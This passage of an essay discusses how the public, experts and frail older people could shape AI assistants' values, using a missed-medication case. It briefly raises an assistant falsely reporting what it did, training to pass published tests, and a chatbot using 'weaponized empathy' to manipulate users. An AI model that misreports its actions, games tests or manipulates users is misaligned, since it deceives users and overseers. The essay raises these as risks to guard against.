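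OpenAI's reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered safety policy, product plans and risks that participants could not have seen in a single conversation, such as large-scale manipulation. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and acknowledges that it may have misread them. This was consultation, though OpenAI described the process more openly than most companies do. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), earlier participatory work on alignment had the same weakness, because people gave input but had no power over the final model. Companies have commercial reasons to keep that power.

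OpenAI says its participants varied widely in age, gender, race, education and use of AI, but it does not list disability or frailty. Anyone who reviewed all 20 prompts had to read and rank 80 responses, which would exhaust many frail people and be too hard for many people with cognitive impairment.

Participants also judged each response without weighing one principle against another, a limitation that OpenAI points out. In the medicine case, someone could give a high rank to a response that respects privacy on one prompt and to a response that prevents a stroke on the next. The company would learn that this person likes both, but not which they would choose when the two conflict.

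### The public states aims and experts write rules

People who rate a response have to combine what they want with a guess about what the response will do. Someone who wants the daughter to be messaged automatically may only want to prevent a stroke, and may be wrong about how much the message would help. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) try to separate the goal from the guess by having members of the public say what a chatbot should achieve and experts work out which behaviour would achieve it.

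The researchers tried the method on conversations about mental health, which they divided into general questions, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans discussed what a chatbot should bring about, what it should avoid and which values it should respect. A language model drafted aims from the statements that had support across different groups, and about seven mental health experts improved the wording. Another group of about 300 members of the public then voted on the aims. The researchers kept an aim if more than 75% of voters supported it overall and more than 66% did so in every demographic group.

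The experts then wrote between nine and 27 rules for each type of conversation. In high-risk situations, for example, the public wanted users to avoid impulsive actions. A matching rule bars the chatbot from giving unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner."

Support for the final sets of aims ranged from 96% to 98% and was at least 92% in every group. A language model then used the rules to score 65 chatbot responses, and its scores closely matched experts' judgements of how well the responses served the aims (a correlation of 0.84). The sample is small, however, and a close match with experts does not guarantee that users would benefit.

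The method suits people who can say what they want but cannot judge the assistant's advice. The woman with the pill box could say that she wants to avoid a stroke and to decide who knows about her health, without knowing anything about her anticoagulant. A pharmacist could then work out how long a dose can safely wait. But someone still has to decide what happens when her two aims conflict, and the aims may have had high support partly because nobody had to choose between them.

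The conflict comes back in the scoring. Each expert says whether a rule would help or hurt each aim. The share who say it helps, minus the share who say it hurts, gives a number between −1 and 1. The average of these numbers across all the aims is the rule's weight. A response then scores

Σ (adherence to the rule × weight of the rule) / Σ (weight of the rule)

where adherence runs from −1 for breaking a rule to 1 for following it. Suppose a panel assesses two rules for the medicine assistant:

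| Rule | Avoiding a stroke | Deciding who knows | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before messaging a relative | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Message a relative after a missed dose | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

An assistant that messages the daughter without asking breaks the first rule and follows the second, so it scores (−0.4 + 0.1) / 0.5 = −0.6. But this calculation treats the two aims as equally important. If avoiding a stroke counted three times as much, the weights would become 0.1 and 0.45, and the same behaviour would score about +0.64. The experts' opinions of the rules and the public's support for the aims are the same in both cases.

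Konya and colleagues asked the public to rank the aims, but their score gives each aim equal weight. Designers of the medicine assistant could show frail users the consequences of each choice, then ask how they would trade one aim against the other. Otherwise, whoever designs the formula will decide the trade-off.

The method also provides no way to check whether the assistant did what it reported. The scoring model reads only the response, so "I have asked your mother" would earn full marks even if it were false.

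The sample is another weakness. The oldest age group was "55 and over", which groups a working woman of 56 with a man of 93 in a care home. Participants were also keener on AI than other Americans. 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a 2023 national survey.

### When the majority overrules the people affected

Suppose the maker of the medicine assistant holds a vote instead of consulting the experts. It asks 1,000 people whether the assistant should alert a relative automatically or ask the user first. Twenty of them are frail people who would use the assistant, and they answer as the workshop participants did. Of the other 980, 80% favour automatic alerts.

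| | Ask first | Alert automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 20 frail users | 15 | 5 |
| 980 others | 196 | 784 |
| Everyone | 211 (21%) | 789 (79%) |

Automatic alerts win easily, although three quarters of the people whose tablets are affected oppose them. Most of the 980 are giving an opinion about somebody else's life, as the healthy volunteers in Stockholm did. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises this problem with Anthropic's earlier experiment in drafting a constitution with public input. The principles that most participants chose would govern the model even for users who had rejected them.

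The two-part test that Konya and colleagues used would block this result. Automatic alerts pass the overall threshold of 75%, but only 25% of frail users support them, below the 66% required in every group. Asking first fails both thresholds, so the company would have no rule and would probably decide for itself. The test protects frail people only if the survey records who is frail. If it recorded only age, the 20 frail users might be scattered among 200 healthy people over 55, and nobody would notice that they disagreed.

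The opposite mistake would be to treat the 20 as representative of all frail people. With 15 out of 20 in favour, the 95% confidence interval for the share of frail users who want to be asked runs from about 51% to 91%. The company would need about 72 frail respondents to estimate that share to within ten percentage points, and about 288 to estimate it to within five.

Even those calculations assume that the company picks frail people at random. A thousand volunteers who are well enough to attend a workshop could still give a misleading answer. People with severe frailty might care less about privacy because they already depend on others for everything, or they might care more because they have so little of it left.

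A company could have the assistant ask before sending an alert by default and let each person switch to automatic alerts. Asking first is the safer default because nobody can take back a message once it has been read. But people who can't use the settings are left with the default, so a woman with moderate dementia who would have liked automatic alerts may never get them unless somebody asks her.

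### Do models share older people's values?

An assistant already has tendencies from its training before anyone writes a rule or changes a setting, and these may suit some ages better than others. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared six language models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of six age groups in 62 countries. The models' answers were generally closer to those of younger people, especially in the United States. This tendency was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

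The models were of the GPT-3.5 generation or smaller. The study also ranks age groups by how close they are to a model, which doesn't show whether the differences between groups are large enough to matter.

The results for newer models are less clear-cut. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with those of 50,116 people in Europe and Israel. For each question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of possible answers, then subtracted the result from 1. Two answers two steps apart on a six-point scale therefore score 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

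On average, the youngest and oldest people agreed slightly less with the models than everyone else did. But the pattern differed between models, and whether an older person was relatively well or badly matched depended mainly on the model. Differences by country, religion, wealth and education were clearer. People in Sweden scored about 0.09 higher than people in Bulgaria, and Protestants about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more money and education also agreed more with the models.

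The survey covers only people in private households, so it leaves out residents of care homes. Neither study reports results for frail people or people with cognitive impairment. Agreement on survey questions is also a loose guide to a model's behaviour, since a model might match a woman's answers on religion and trust and still message her daughter without asking the woman first.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied something closer to the medicine case. They asked models to choose between following a social norm and allowing someone's personal preference, and varied the age, gender and country of the people involved. The models were slightly more likely to allow younger people's preferences. The effect of age was only about 1%, compared with 7.8% for country, and the main tests used small models. Still, a developer could easily check for an age effect by running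 the same missed-dose conversation twice and changing only the user's age from 83 to 38.

Telling an assistant its user's age does not reliably bring its answers closer to the values of that age group. When Liu and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, its answers moved no closer to those of the matching American age group in eight of 13 categories of values. More recent studies on other subjects are no more encouraging. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compares simulated survey answers with real ones from four European countries, where adults under 35 are lonelier than those over 65. Only a DeepSeek model ranked the two groups correctly in all four countries.

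*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in 17 models that rated people's emotional reactions to pictures. Stating an age changed the ratings, but the changes did not match the differences between real people of different ages. The correlation between these changes and the real differences never exceeded 0.1, although about 0.6 was attainable. An assistant that is told only that its user is 83 may therefore act on a stereotype of old age.

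### A profile of one person's values

Developers could instead ask each user what matters to her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use a 57-item questionnaire in which respondents rate how similar they are to the people described. The ratings give scores for 19 values, such as security, tradition and independence of action, relative to the respondent's own average.

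When the user asks for advice, a classifier rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and instructs the model to favour the two values with the highest products. It also lists relevant values that the user cares less about.

The researchers tested the method with 152 real profiles and invented dilemmas. A language model rated the values expressed in each response, and the researchers measured how well the order of those values matched the user's own priorities. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Another model rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

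| What the model received | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The values most relevant to the question | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Those values, plus special training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details made almost no difference, which is another reason to ask people about their values rather than guess from their age. Choosing a few relevant values worked better than supplying all 19. But the improvement was much smaller in human ratings than in these figures. On a six-point scale, readers rated the targeted values at 4.62 in responses that used relevant values and 4.44 in ordinary ones. The main tests also used a small model and no real conversations.

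A profile may not settle what the assistant should do about the missed dose either. Suppose the woman scores 1.1 for independence of action and 0.9 for personal security, and the classifier rates both as fully relevant. The system would instruct the assistant to favour both, which would not settle whether to send the message.

The questionnaire would also be difficult for many people with cognitive impairment, because they would have to compare themselves with an invented person 57 times. A designer could use fewer questions or picture cards, but would need to check that the adapted version still measures the same values.

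### Values inferred from conversation

An assistant might infer people's values from what they say instead of giving them the questionnaire. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend. A language model then answered the same kind of 57-item questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

The model's answers matched the person's own exactly in 30% of cases and came within one point on a six-point scale in 64%. The overall correlation was moderate, at about 0.58. The model tended to overestimate how much people cared about independence and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

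The model also took a person's silence about a value as a sign that they did not care about it. One man had rated living in a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject to Day. When he read the model's confident explanation, he began to agree with it and doubt his own answer: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The woman with the pill box might never mention privacy to her assistant because nobody has yet invaded it, and the assistant could conclude that she does not mind who knows about her tablets.

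All 20 participants were in their twenties, and they sent an average of 159 messages each. Many older people would provide much less data, and few of those Tamura and colleagues tested had ever used a language model. Someone with dementia might also repeat one worry many times because she has forgotten mentioning it, and a model could wrongly treat the repetition as a sign of importance.

### The price of a personal assistant

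Personalisation keeps the majority from deciding for the minority, but the assistant has to hold more information about each person. A profile that ranks 19 values reveals far more than an "ask me first" switch, and if a daughter set up the tablet, she may be able to read the profile. If she learned that her mother put independence far above safety, she could use this to argue for a care home.

A company could also use the profile to influence the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice that fits a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, whether or not it is good for them. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for a chatbot that appears to understand someone and uses this to mislead them. Suppose the assistant knows that the woman cares most about her family, and its maker earns money from relatives who subscribe to alerts. "Your daughter would sleep better if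 she knew" may then be the sentence most likely to change her mind.

Developers could limit how the assistant uses what it knows about a user's values. It could use them to word a reminder or decide which question to ask, but not to argue against a setting she has chosen. Some rules should also stay fixed whatever the settings. For example, neither a user nor a relative with the password should be able to turn off the rule that the assistant tells the truth about whether an order went through.

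Personal settings are harder still when a user's mental capacity changes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method assumes that values stay fairly stable, and perhaps they do in most adults. But a woman who turned off alerts at 83 may have dementia at 86 and no longer understand what the setting does. If the assistant never asks her again, it may keep following a choice she would not make now. If it switches the alerts on because it detects signs of confusion, it overrules her based on a guess.

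A better arrangement would leave that decision to people. The setting could record the date and her reason in her own words, such as "I don't want to be fussed over." It could also name someone to review it with her once a year or after a hospital stay, preferably someone who does not receive the alerts. The assistant could tell that person about signs of confusion if the woman had agreed in advance. Until the review, the assistant would keep her setting.

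### Tests that frail people write

Frail people can also help to write the evaluations. OpenAI let participants add their own criteria for judging responses. A community could go further and write whole tests, each describing a situation, the behaviour the community expects and the behaviour it would consider a failure. Engineers would turn each situation into simulated cases and run them on every version of the assistant.

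| Situation | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| "Ask me first" is on, and she answers "yes, yes, later" to two reminders | No message reaches her daughter until she agrees to one |
| "Ask me first" is on, and she has not responded at all for three hours | Her daughter receives a message |
| Automatic alerts are on, and she misses a dose | Her daughter receives a message |
| She says she has taken the tablet, but the box is still shut | The assistant does not tell her to take another |

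These tests keep details that the other three forms lose. The exception for someone who doesn't answer has its own test. The wishes of the five people who wanted automatic alerts do too, because the tests depend on the setting and the two groups don't have to agree.

The criteria should describe events that a computer can record. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people to rate the logic of the same responses, the raters barely agreed (a weighted kappa of 0.10). A criterion such as "treats her with respect" would probably cause similar disagreement. Using a criterion such as "no message reaches her daughter" would avoid this problem, as long as the test checks the record of messages rather than the assistant's account of them. Respect still matters, but people would have to judge it, and frail people should be among them.

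An assistant that passes its tests may still make mistakes in real use. If it makes none in 100 simulated cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). At that rate, 10,000 real missed doses would lead to 300 unwanted messages. Developers might also train the assistant on the published tests until it passed them without behaving any better elsewhere. The community should therefore keep some of its tests secret and write new ones from time to time.

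People with cognitive impairment may think of situations that engineers would miss. A woman might ask the same question three times, call the assistant by her late husband's name, or say that she has taken her pill when she means yesterday's. With her permission, a facilitator could record such moments and turn them into tests, and a pharmacist could supply the medically correct answers.

A community can also run its tests without the developer's consent. An organisation led by people with dementia could run them on the medicine assistant and publish the results. The organisation could not force the company to change anything, but buyers could use the results to compare products.
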